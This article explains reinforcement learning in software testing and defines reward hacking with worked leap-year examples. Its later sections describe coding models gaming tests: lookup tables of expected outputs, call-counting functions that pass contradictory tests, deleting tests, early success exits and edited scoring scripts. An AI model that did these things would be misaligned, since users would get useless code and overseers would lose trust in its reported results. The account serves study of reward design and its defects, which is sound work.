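# Reinforcement learning in automated software testing: reward design and the gaming of test suites

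## Software testing, reinforcement learning and where they meet

Reinforcement learning in automated software testing uses agents that learn by trial and error to check programs, or to write programs that tests then check. An agent here is any system that picks actions one after another. It receives a number, called a reward, for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. Some agents tap and type in a running application to find screens or crashes that nobody has seen. Language models, which produce text and code piece by piece, learn in the same way to write tests, or to write code for which they receive a reward when it passes tests.

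People want software that works and tests that would fail if it did not. No formula computes that, so developers reward a measurable proxy, such as lines of code reached, failures caused or tests passed. An agent can sometimes raise the proxy in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call gaming, specification gaming or reward hacking. How easily an agent can do this depends on details of testing, most of which a one-line function can show.

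### Test cases and the oracle problem

The function takes a year and returns true if the year is a leap year. In the programming language Python it reads:

```
def is_leap(y):
    return y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder after division. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. For example, 2024 and 2000 are leap years, but 2023 and 1900 are not.

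A test case pairs an input with an expected result. For example, a test of a leap-year function might call `is_leap(1900)` and expect false. A test suite is a collection of test cases, and a program passes the suite when every result matches the expected one. Inputs for `is_leap` are easy to generate, since any whole number will do. Expected results are harder to obtain because they must come from a source other than the function under test, whose correctness is in doubt.

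An oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on an input is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and sort the research since then by where the verdict comes from. Of the 694 publications they gathered for 1978 to 2012, 317 concern oracles based on formal specifications, and 245 concern oracles derived from other artefacts, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concern implicit oracles, as when a tool treats every crash as a fault, and the remaining 56 deal with cases where no automated oracle exists and a person has to judge the result.

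The implicit oracle can be used without knowing what the program is meant to do. It is useless for the leap-year function, though, because a version that returns false for every year never crashes. Comparing the program's output with that of a second program that does the same job catches more errors. Groce, in *Coverage Rewarded*, checked a splay tree (a search structure that rearranges itself as it is used) by running a plain binary search tree beside it and comparing their answers after every call. This method requires a second program, and it misses any mistake the two programs share.

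Barr and colleagues also define errors in an oracle by comparing it with a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They note that, in general, no oracle can be both. The terms also apply to test suites that judge whole programs. A suite whose only test requires true for 2024 will accept the body `return y%4==0`, which wrongly returns true for 1900. That suite is unsound, or leaky. A suite that mistakenly requires true for 1900 is incomplete, because it rejects the correct function. Either defect makes the reward faulty when a model trains on the suite.

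### Coverage and mutants

Writing good expected results is hard, so people often measure a test suite by how much of the program it runs. Coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or states that the tests reach. Line coverage counts executed lines, branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, and path coverage counts whole routes through the code.

A test that calls `is_leap(2024)` and ignores the result achieves 100% line coverage, because the function's body is a single line and the call executes it. Yet the test cannot fail unless the function crashes. If the body were replaced with `return False`, the test would still pass with 100% coverage. Line coverage also overstates how much of the code runs. Python stops evaluating an `or` as soon as the left side is true, so for 2024 it never computes `y%400==0`. A finer measure that counted each condition separately would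 reveal that gap but not the missing check, because no coverage measure of this kind depends on whether the test checks the result.

Mutation testing goes back to DeMillo and colleagues in 1978, according to *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018). A mutant is a copy of the program with one small fault planted in it, and a test kills the mutant if it exposes the fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite kills. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024), the usual defence of using small faults to model real bugs rests on the hypotheses that programmers write nearly correct code and that tests which catch simple errors also catch more complicated ones.

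Here are five mutants of the leap-year function, each with one change:

- the first `==` becomes `!=`
- `and` becomes `or`
- the last `==` becomes `!=`
- `400` becomes `200`
- the last `==` becomes `<=`

The fifth is a dud. In Python the remainder after dividing by 400 is never negative, so "at most zero" and "equal to zero" mean the same thing and no test can tell the copy from the original. Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant. It explains why the literature has two versions of the score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* divides by all the mutants generated, whereas *Sentinel* (2021) divides by the non-equivalent ones only. Four suites, each larger or stricter than the one before, come out like this:

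| Suite | Line coverage | Mutants killed | Score over all five | Score over the four real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, result unchecked | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 true | 100% | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| as above, plus 2023 false, 1900 false, 2000 true | 100% | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| as above, plus 1800 false | 100% | 4 | 80% | 100% |

Coverage stays the same while the suite goes from worthless to fairly good. The last column is more informative, but testers often can't compute it. As *Sentinel* explains, deciding which mutants are equivalent is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can do it for every program, so testers usually compute the score as if there were no equivalent mutants. A tester who sees 80% then cannot tell from the number alone whether a test is missing or a surviving mutant is equivalent.

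*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* cites evidence that the mutation score is a better proxy than coverage for finding real faults. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* adds that the relation is not linear, and that a suite's ability to reveal faults improves significantly only once its score is high. A reward that gives the same credit for every killed mutant would therefore give a lot of credit for early kills that may do little to help detect real faults.

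### How reinforcement learning works

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard framework of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state. Its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the learned rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Rewards can be negative. In one concurrency testing study from the survey, Mukherjee and colleagues penalized injecting a failure message by 1,000 because it could end the exploration too early.

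An agent that cared only about the next reward would never work through five dull screens to reach a crash on the sixth. So the quantity it maximises is a sum over time, with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth action is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, when the first action is taken. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the problem reduces to a multi-armed bandit, which has no states, only a set of actions with unknown payoffs. Some fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs, use this bandit form to decide how to alter the next input.

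Two families of method do most of the work in testing. Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, namely the discounted reward to expect after taking it and acting as well as possible from then on. The best values satisfy the equation

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows (or an average over such states, if chance plays a part). Suppose an "export" button on an app's settings screen triggers a crash worth 1, after which the run ends. Pressing it has the value 1. Opening the settings from the home screen earns nothing itself but leads there, so its value is 0.9, and signing in to reach the home screen is worth 0.81. Repeated runs spread the value backwards from the crash in this way, and the agent needs no prior model of the app. It mostly takes the action with the highest value, and now and then a random one, so that it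 does not settle too early on the first good thing it finds. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead; this is a deep Q-network.

Q-learning is awkward to apply to a language model because each action is a choice of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a huge vocabulary, and the state is all the text so far, which hardly ever repeats. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. They raise the probability of actions that came before high reward and lower that of the others. PPO (proximal policy optimization), long a common choice, limits how much each update can change the policy, and language-model versions usually also penalize the model for drifting far from where it started.

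*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO converts each answer's reward $R_i$ into an advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it doesn't need a separate network to estimate values.

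### Explorer, test writer, coder

An explorer operates a running program in search of new behaviour or failures. Its state describes where the program is now, such as the current screen and its buttons in a phone app. Its action is an operation such as a tap, a typed string or a function call. It typically earns a reward for reaching something new, such as a line of code, a screen or a crash. Much depends on how the designer describes the state. If two web pages with the same layout but different text count as two states, the number of states can become very large, so several studies in the survey by Wang and colleagues merge such pages. On the leap-year function, an explorer would pick years. If it earns one point each time one of the three conditions is true or false for the first time, the years 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000 collect all six points. Without an oracle to check the answer, the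 explorer would collect the same six points from a function that computed the three conditions correctly and then returned the wrong result.

A test writer produces test cases. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023) define this role for a language model in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*. The state is the prompt, which contains the method to test, together with every token written so far. The action is the next token, and the reward arrives once, when the test is complete. Competing proposals for what the reward should measure range from the tidiness of the test to its ability to expose wrong programs. Before any such training, 31% of the tests that Steenhoek and colleagues generated with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, contained no assertion, the statement that compares a result with an expected value. The unchecked call with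 2024 is therefore a realistic example. In addition, 37% of the tests did not call the method they were supposed to test.

The coder writes or repairs programs. Its state is the task description plus the code so far, its action is again the next token, and its reward comes from running tests. When the coder works as an agent inside a software project, the state also includes files and command output, and an action may be an edit or a command, which gives it many more ways to affect the result. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) describes CURE, a training method in which one model alternates between writing code and writing tests. The model receives a point for each trusted test its program passes, and is also rewarded for writing tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

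Suppose a coding model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at the leap-year function, and the only test expects true for 2024. Two attempts pass and six fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one passing attempt is the correct function and the other is `return True`, the update reinforces both equally, because the advantages are calculated only from the rewards.

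Developers nonetheless have a reason to prefer tests to the main alternative, a neural network trained to score answers, because tests were expected to be hard to game. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised), a survey, reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used only fixed rules, including code execution, to reward its first stage of training. They avoided neural scorers at that stage to prevent reward hacking.

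### From container classes to language models

Reinforcement learning has been used in software testing for about twenty years. Around 2011, Groce rewarded an agent for new coverage of container classes such as trees and lists, and knew of only one earlier attempt, by Veanes and colleagues in 2006. Interest grew after 2015, when DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari video games from raw pixels. Software engineers saw that an agent able to play a game could also test it, by playing as people would and running into its faults. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) reviews this work, along with the accompanying work on testing graphical interfaces and autonomous vehicles.

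In the best available count of later work, Wang and colleagues found 115 studies in 22 software-engineering conferences and journals between January 2015 and May 2025, 85 of them since 2022. Quality assurance accounts for 83 studies, or 72%, and test generation alone for 49. The systems under test include Android apps, compilers, web interfaces, smart contracts and a flight-control system. In DeepCollision, a tool for testing self-driving cars, the reward is the probability of a crash. Other agents reorder existing tests so that failures show up sooner. Q-learning appears in 27 of the studies and deep Q-networks in 22, which is consistent with most agents in the field choosing among a limited set of taps or calls. Only 7.8% of the studies used industrial data, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and purpose-built settings.

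The survey is less useful on language models because its search excluded machine-learning conferences and unpublished manuscripts. It does include CovRL, a fuzzer for JavaScript interpreters in which a language model alters inputs, rather than writing whole tests, and is rewarded for coverage. Researchers began training models to write whole tests at about the same time. Steenhoek and colleagues first posted their work in October 2023, and CURE followed in June 2025. By that November, *HarnessLLM* (2025) was applying reinforcement learning to generate entire test harnesses, the code that feeds a program its inputs and checks its outputs.

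## What counts as gaming a reward built on tests

To describe gaming as raising a proxy in ways that defeat its purpose leaves a lot to whoever decides what the purpose was. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and it does without the word "purpose". They compare the proxy with a true reward, which scores what people really want. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

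$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no switch between the policies under consideration does this, the rewards are unhackable.

### A lookup table that outscores a better program

Take the leap-year function over the years 1900 to 2299, a full 400-year cycle with 97 leap years. Let the true reward be the share of those years on which a program is right. Let the proxy be the share it passes of four visible tests: 2024 true, 2023 false, 1900 false, 2000 true. Five programs a coder might write come out like this:

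| Program | Visible tests passed | Years right, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| the correct function | 4 of 4 | 400 |
| the same, with 200 in place of 400 | 4 of 4 | 399 |
| `y%4==0` | 3 of 4 | 397 |
| a lookup table of the four tested answers, false for every other year | 4 of 4 | 305 |
| `return False` | 2 of 4 | 303 |

The rule `y%4==0` is wrong only for 1900, 2100 and 2200, one of which is in the tests. The lookup table passes every test but misses 95 of the 97 leap years. A coder that switches from the rule to the table passes one more test but gets 92 more years wrong, so the test score, which is the proxy, ranks the table higher even though the rule is more accurate. An all-or-nothing reward widens the gap, since the rule earns 0 and the table earns 1.

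In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in a far larger program. They had coding agents build a C compiler against a visible test suite and held back a second suite. One run produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in that run, the agent produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure favoured high visible scores, so it selected the table.

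### When no reversal is possible

Tests can't be gamed if the coder is limited to certain sets of programs. Suppose it can write only three: the correct function, `y%4==0` and `return False`. The tests and the true reward both rank them in that order, so no switch from one to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

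But a language model samples programs, so its policy is a probability distribution over them. A model that always writes `y%4==0` has a proxy reward of 0.75 and a true reward of 0.9925. A model that writes the correct function 60% of the time and `return False` 40% of the time averages $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$ on the proxy and $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7575 = 0.903$ on the true reward. The second model has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so the reversal reappears even though the list of programs hasn't changed.

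The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers all such cases. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy and every policy obtained by slightly adjusting its probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, then either one of them scores all the policies equally or both rank them identically. The set of all policies that choose actions by the current state meets the condition. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable reward also meets it, so the theorem still applies if we consider only well-trained models.

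This follows from the linearity of a policy's average reward, which is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If no small change in the weights raises one such sum while lowering another, both must increase in the same direction, so they rank all policies the same way.

This result shows that gaming could happen, but it is only weak evidence that it will. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The mixed model shows how strict the definition is, since it counts as half of a reversal even though neither of its programs games anything. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score is usually harmless, because training moves away from it. The exception is a simple policy that appears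 early in training. If a coding model first learns `y%4==0`, its developers may conclude that passing more tests means getting more years right, shortly before further training produces the table.

### Goodhart's law and the choice of baseline

The general concern predates this literature. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

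Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a rival definition based on a similar idea. They object that an unhackable proxy in Skalse's sense must equal the true reward up to scale, which designers can rarely achieve. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars drive as people do. Trained cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway flowed freely and the cars behind them never arrived. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

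For the leap-year function, suppose an untrained model writes `y%4==0`, `return False` and the correct function equally often. Across those three programs, the share of tests passed (the proxy) has a correlation of about 0.88 with the share of years right (the true reward), so the four tests are a decent proxy. The untrained model's average true reward is 0.917. If the trained model writes only the lookup table, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 0.7625, which is hacking by this definition.

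The verdict depends on the baseline, though. Suppose instead that the untrained model writes `return False` 99 times in 100 and the correct function once. Its average true reward is then about 0.760, and training it to write the lookup table raises that, because the table gets 2000 and 2024 right. The proxy reward rises too, so the change isn't gaming under either definition. Most people would still call the table gaming. Comparing scores can show whether a policy is worse than the one before it, but somebody has to read the code to recognise a worthless method that does no harm.

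### Mistakes, overfitting, tampering and faulty tests

A programmer who misremembers 400 as 200 writes the second program in the table. It fails only on 2200, but it passes all four tests and so earns the same reward as the correct function. This is an honest mistake, and nothing in the code depends on which years the tests use. The contents of the lookup table, however, make sense only as a response to those four tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) makes about the same distinction. Its instructions tell a model acting as judge to count an edit as a hack if its purpose is to pass the tests without solving the general problem correctly. They also list signs that a reader can find in the code itself, such as a counter that makes the function give different answers to the same input.

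*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit more broadly, as any patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the gold patch, the repair accepted as correct. By that definition, the slip from 400 to 200 is also an exploit. The definition suits an audit of a test suite, because the gap in the tests is the same size whether a coder exploits it deliberately or by accident, but it is not grounds for accusing a coder of wrongdoing.

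Overfitting is harder to classify. When Zhao and colleagues had agents build an SQL database, the agents often wrote separate handlers for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering data. Each handler passed the visible tests for its own feature, but the handlers shared no record of which columns existed, so queries that combined features broke. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking, yet they include such cases in the gap they use to measure reward hacking. The database's scores resemble those of the lookup table. But someone might adopt separate handlers, which are a poor design, without ever having seen the tests, and that is a good reason to call the result overfitting.

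Tampering changes the measurement without improving the program. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gives examples such as editing the code that checks the work or rewriting a scoring script. On the leap-year function, a coder could delete the 1900 test or make the program exit with a success code before any check runs. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but they consider its boundary with other kinds imprecise because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments that leave too much open, and also calls that boundary fuzzy. Distinguishing tampering from other reward hacking still matters in practice, because a new test for 2028, a leap year that the lookup table gets wrong, would expose the table but would not stop a coder from deleting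 the test file.

When a test is wrong, the suite is at fault rather than the coder. If a test mistakenly lists 1900 as a leap year, the correct function passes three of the four tests and `y%4==0` passes all four. A coder given a vague task description might infer from the tests that the user wants the simpler rule. That coder is not gaming the reward, although its code is wrong and training will reinforce it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking the model's training tasks for passing solutions that exploited gaps in the tests and for hidden tests that required assumptions the task did not support.

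### Hard cases

Suppose the specification for a leap-year function requires it to return true for 1900, to match an old file format that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Correct code may then begin with `if y == 1900: return True`. If 1900 is also among the tests, as it may well be, a tool that searches for branches on tested inputs would flag this one. The branch isn't gaming, because the specification makes true the correct output for 1900, so the code earns the true reward as well as the test reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes hard-coding as recognising test inputs and returning the expected outputs without following the intended logic, but here the branch is the intended logic.

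Shortcuts that the instructions permit are harder to classify. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a prompt that makes passing the grading script the agent's only goal and treats the task description as only a guide. An agent that replies with the lookup table has followed that prompt. Whether it has gamed the reward depends on which true reward is meant. The table fully satisfies the instruction but is useless to anyone who later needs the leap years of the 2030s. The formal definition covers this case because it defines hackability as a relation between two rewards, both of which must be specified. Any remaining disagreement is about whose wishes the second reward should represent, and the mathematics can't resolve that.

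Exploiting tests still counts as gaming when the tests are contradictory. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately includes such tests. Some of its suites contain a test that contradicts the specification, and others contain two tests that require different results for the same input. If one test requires true for 2024 and another requires false, no correct function can pass both, but a function that counts its calls and changes its answer on the second can. This is a clear reversal under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because switching from the correct function to the counting one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

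Zhong and colleagues told their agents to put the specification ahead of the tests, so they could treat any pass as cheating. They also tried letting agents stop and flag the task for a human, which is what a conscientious programmer would do. An ordinary test-based reward gives no credit for that. GRPO, the method from the previous section, scores attempts relative to one another. If one of eight attempts passes the contradictory suite with a counter and the other seven are correct but fail, a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure gives the counter an advantage of about +2.65 and each correct function about −0.38. The update therefore moves the model away from correct code and towards the trick, even though the fault began in the suite.

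### Whether intent matters

Thaman categorizes episodes by what agents did, not what they intended, using command logs, records of file access and changes to protected files. The benchmark does offer some evidence about intent, because among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale. In these rationales, the models typically presented the shortcut as sensible. One model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. It clearly understood the measurement, but it may not have thought of this as cheating. Thaman also notes that written reasoning can be an unfaithful account of how a model reached its decision.

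Intent doesn't affect the training update. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training strengthens whatever earns the reward, whether that is a genuine fix or a way round the task. An accidental lookup table is therefore reinforced as much as a deliberate one. Intent matters more when people decide how far to trust the resulting model, since a model that looks for weak tests will probably look for them elsewhere, while one that confused 200 with 400 has made an ordinary error. However, a definition of gaming based on motives would be very hard to apply. Asking whether the code makes sense without the tests identifies most of the same cases and requires only the code.

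### From finite tests to gaming, premise by premise

The argument that training on tests leads to gaming runs as follows:

1. A test suite checks finitely many inputs.
2. So some wrong programs pass it.
3. Wrong programs that pass earn the same reward as right ones.
4. Training will therefore find them.

A finite test suite can cover every input when there are few of them. If the function only has to handle the years 1900 to 2299, 400 tests are enough. Real software rarely has such a small input range. A developer with a trusted reference solution could also draw new years at random for every attempt, so that there is no fixed list to memorise. With ten random years, the crude lookup table would pass about 7% of the time, but the function with the subtler error, 200 in place of 400, would still pass about 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues concede that even their held-out suites are finite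 and cannot certify that a program is correct.

Some wrong programs are then almost mathematically certain to pass. There are $2^{400}$ ways to answer true or false for 400 years, and $2^{396}$ of them agree with the four visible tests. All but one of those are wrong. Nearly all of them are arbitrary patterns of answers that no coder would write, so their number matters less than how much probability a model gives them. Four tests are fairly good at catching the mistakes people actually make, such as forgetting the century rule, and a model trained on human code will at first make mostly those mistakes.

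A wrong program that passes the tests earns as much as a right one only if the tests alone determine the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training in which a second model examined code that had passed the tests, and any submission it classed as a successful hack received no reward. Such a judge would probably catch the lookup table easily. But its verdict is also a proxy, and it comes from a neural network, a kind of scorer that DeepSeek-R1's developers at first avoided for fear of hacking. The objection therefore holds against a reward based only on tests, but it has to be argued separately for a reward that combines tests with a judge.

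The last premise is the weakest. The update can reinforce gaming only if at least one attempt contains an exploit. Where the tests accept all correct code, gaming never earns more reward than a correct solution, so it has an advantage only over honest attempts that fail. Whether training favors gaming therefore depends heavily on how often honest attempts succeed.

A loophole that training rarely exploits on an easy task can account for most attempts on a hard one. Suppose an attempt passes honestly with probability $h$ and by gaming with probability $g$, and assume for simplicity that training scales both up in proportion until no failures remain. Gaming then makes up $g/(g+h)$ of all attempts. If $g$ starts at 1%, that share is about 2% when $h$ starts at 50%, 50% when $h$ starts at 1%, and 91% when $h$ starts at 0.1%. Real training won't preserve the proportions exactly, and practice on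 other tasks may raise $h$ along the way.

Thaman tested something close to this. The benchmark gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in standard and hard versions. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same available shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. Every model exploited shortcuts more often on the hard versions. Two Claude models had never done so on the standard versions, and their increase was small enough to be chance. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted a hidden solution file and an exploitable bug in puzzle games, then made the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of their models cheated more as difficulty rose. Explicitly forbidding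 cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Both experiments observed finished models, so they are evidence about when a model takes a shortcut and only indirectly about what training reinforces. *Countdown-Code* (2026) looked at models after reinforcement learning and found less hacking on difficult LeetCode problems than on simpler HumanEval ones, which seems to point the other way. It attributes this to harder problems also making the hack harder to pull off. In the terms of the calculation, $g$ fell along with $h$. Predicting gaming therefore requires knowing how hard the honest solution is compared with the exploit, not just how hard the problem is.

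The two lookup tables are at opposite ends of that scale. The table of expected outputs for the C compiler took 2,900 lines and passed nearly all the visible tests, while the genuine compiler took 7,900 lines and failed almost half of them. The correct leap-year function is a single line, shorter than the table that imitates it, and any current coding model can write it.

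## Rewards for reaching new code and new screens

Even without an oracle, an explorer can record where it has been, and a reward can use that record. The explorer receives a coverage reward when a test runs a part of the program that no earlier test has run, such as a line, a branch or a path. To compute this reward, the tester must insert code that logs what runs (instrumentation). The explorer receives a novelty reward when the program reaches a state that looks new from outside, such as an unfamiliar screen. This works without access to the source code, but someone must decide when two states count as the same.

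A coverage reward on the leap-year function's three conditions gives at most six points, while a novelty reward that counts every year as a new state has no limit. The novelty reward is the same for each of 2025, 2026 and 2027 as for 1900, although those three years run exactly the same code. Conversely, an app can run code for the first time, for instance to save a file, while the screen stays the same.

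Groce used both kinds of reward in 2011. In the sample harness for the splay tree, the agent chooses a call (insert, remove or find) and a number, and it receives a reward of 1,000 whenever the tree's contents, written as a string, are new. In the experiments, the agent instead received rewards for new statements, branches, paths and shapes. A shape is the structure of a container without its values.

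### A reward for every change of screen

The simplest novelty reward compares the current screen only with the one before. Suppose an explorer of a phone app earns 1 each time the screen changes and 5 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can switch between the home screen and the settings for as long as it likes, which is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10.$$

The home screen also holds a form. Filling it in takes five steps, during which the screen stays the same, and the fifth step crashes the app. If the app then restarts and the agent goes back to switching screens, the whole plan is worth

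$$5 \times 0.9^4 + 10 \times 0.9^5 = 3.2805 + 5.9049 \approx 9.19.$$

An agent that has learned these values correctly starts the form only when one of its occasional random actions happens to be the first step. It would then continue to the crash, because the form is worth 10.21 with four steps left. Increasing the crash reward helps only for forms up to a certain length. To beat toggling, the reward must exceed 6.24 for the five-step form and 16.81 for a ten-step form.

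Romdhana, Merlo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Testing of Android Apps*, give this problem as a reason for the reward in ARES, their testing tool. Paying for every change, they say, would reward cycling. Paying only once for each new screen would make rewards too rare to learn from. ARES therefore divides testing into episodes of at least 250 steps, unless a crash ends one early, and clears its record of visited screens at the start of each. Its reward is

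$$r = \begin{cases} +1000 & \text{for an activity not yet seen in this episode, or a crash} \\ -100 & \text{for leaving the app} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An activity is Android's unit for a screen of an app. Once both screens have appeared in an episode, switching between them again earns a reward of −1 per step. But the agent can earn the same rewards again in the next episode. A learned route through ten easy activities earns about 10,000 every time the agent repeats it, even if the tester has already seen all ten many times. Actions within one activity, such as filling in a form, also earn −1 per step until they lead to a crash or another activity.

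### Why "first time reached" depends on history

When the agent is rewarded only for first visits, toggling between two known screens is worth 0 and filling in the form is worth 3.28, so the agent fills in the form. However, such a reward breaks Q-learning's assumption that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Opening the settings from the home screen gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second, though the state and action are the same. The assumption would hold again if the state included the list of screens already visited. But an app with 20 screens has $2^{20}$ such lists, over a million, and the agent would have to learn separate values for each.

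In *Learning-Based Test Programming for Programmers* (2012), Groce, Fern and colleagues described this as in some sense "abusing" the basis of reinforcement learning. The reward is not stationary, because a goal is worth less on the hundredth visit than on the first. They compared the situation to a game against an opponent who never falls for the same trick twice.

Their agent nevertheless learned to improve coverage. Their explanation is that what the agent treats as one state, which they call a context, usually represents many similar program states. If the first visit to a context earns a reward, the next may well reach a different program state and earn another, so going back is sensible for a while.

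The agent can keep returning to a context that has nothing new left, because its estimate of the context's value is an average of past rewards and changes slowly. Suppose the estimate stands at 1, every further visit pays nothing, and each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The agent then needs 16 visits before the estimate drops below that of another context worth 0.2. Groce and colleagues point out that such delays could make a learning agent worse than random testing.

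They consider several fixes. Adding a visit count to the context makes the reward more predictable, but it multiplies the number of contexts and destroys the generalisation that seems to make the method work. Giving more weight to recent rewards is easier. In the example above, an estimate that moved halfway towards the latest reward each time would need three visits instead of 16. But there is no clear principle for choosing the weight, and the right one probably differs from program to program. They prefer a learning algorithm that explicitly models how rewards decline. They also suggest training on many programs in advance, with inputs such as the number of visits since the last reward.

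*DinoDroid* (Zhao, Harrison and Yu, 2022) presents an Android testing tool, built around a deep Q-network, that comes close to that last suggestion. For each button or other control, the network receives the number of times the agent has used it, similar counts for the controls up to three screens beyond it, and the words on it. The counts restore some of the missing history to the state in compressed form, and because they mean the same thing in every app, the network can train on some apps and then test others. The agent receives a reward of 5 when an action increases code coverage or causes a crash with a new error message, and −2 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.6.

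The figures below show the results of the toggling example under each reward. They assume that the agent has already visited both screens, that the form runs no new code before the crash, and that ARES, whose episodes end at a crash, also discounts at 0.9.

| Reward | Toggling for ever | Filling in the form first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per screen change, 5 for a crash | 10 | 9.19 |
| 1 per first visit, 5 for a crash | 0 | 3.28 |
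| ARES | −10 | 653 |
| DinoDroid | −5 | −4.09 |

All except the first favour the form, but DinoDroid's margin is small. If the crash came on the tenth step, the margin would shrink to 0.07, which an error in the network's estimate could easily erase. Real tasks are usually easier than this one because new code runs along the way and earns reward. In an app called Nectroid, DinoDroid managed to add a new site, which takes seven steps from launch. Stoat, a rival tool, reached the last step but chose "Cancel". DinoDroid pressed "OK" on 90% of the pages that offered it beside "Cancel" and a few other controls. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that it had learned that "OK" is more likely to lead to new code.

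### Fading bonuses and waypoints

Groce and colleagues also question whether only the first visit should be rewarded. Test engineers prefer a random suite that catches a fault several times to one that catches it once, because the latter could easily have missed it. They propose rewarding repeat visits at a declining rate, which reduces the problem of changing rewards but doesn't remove it.

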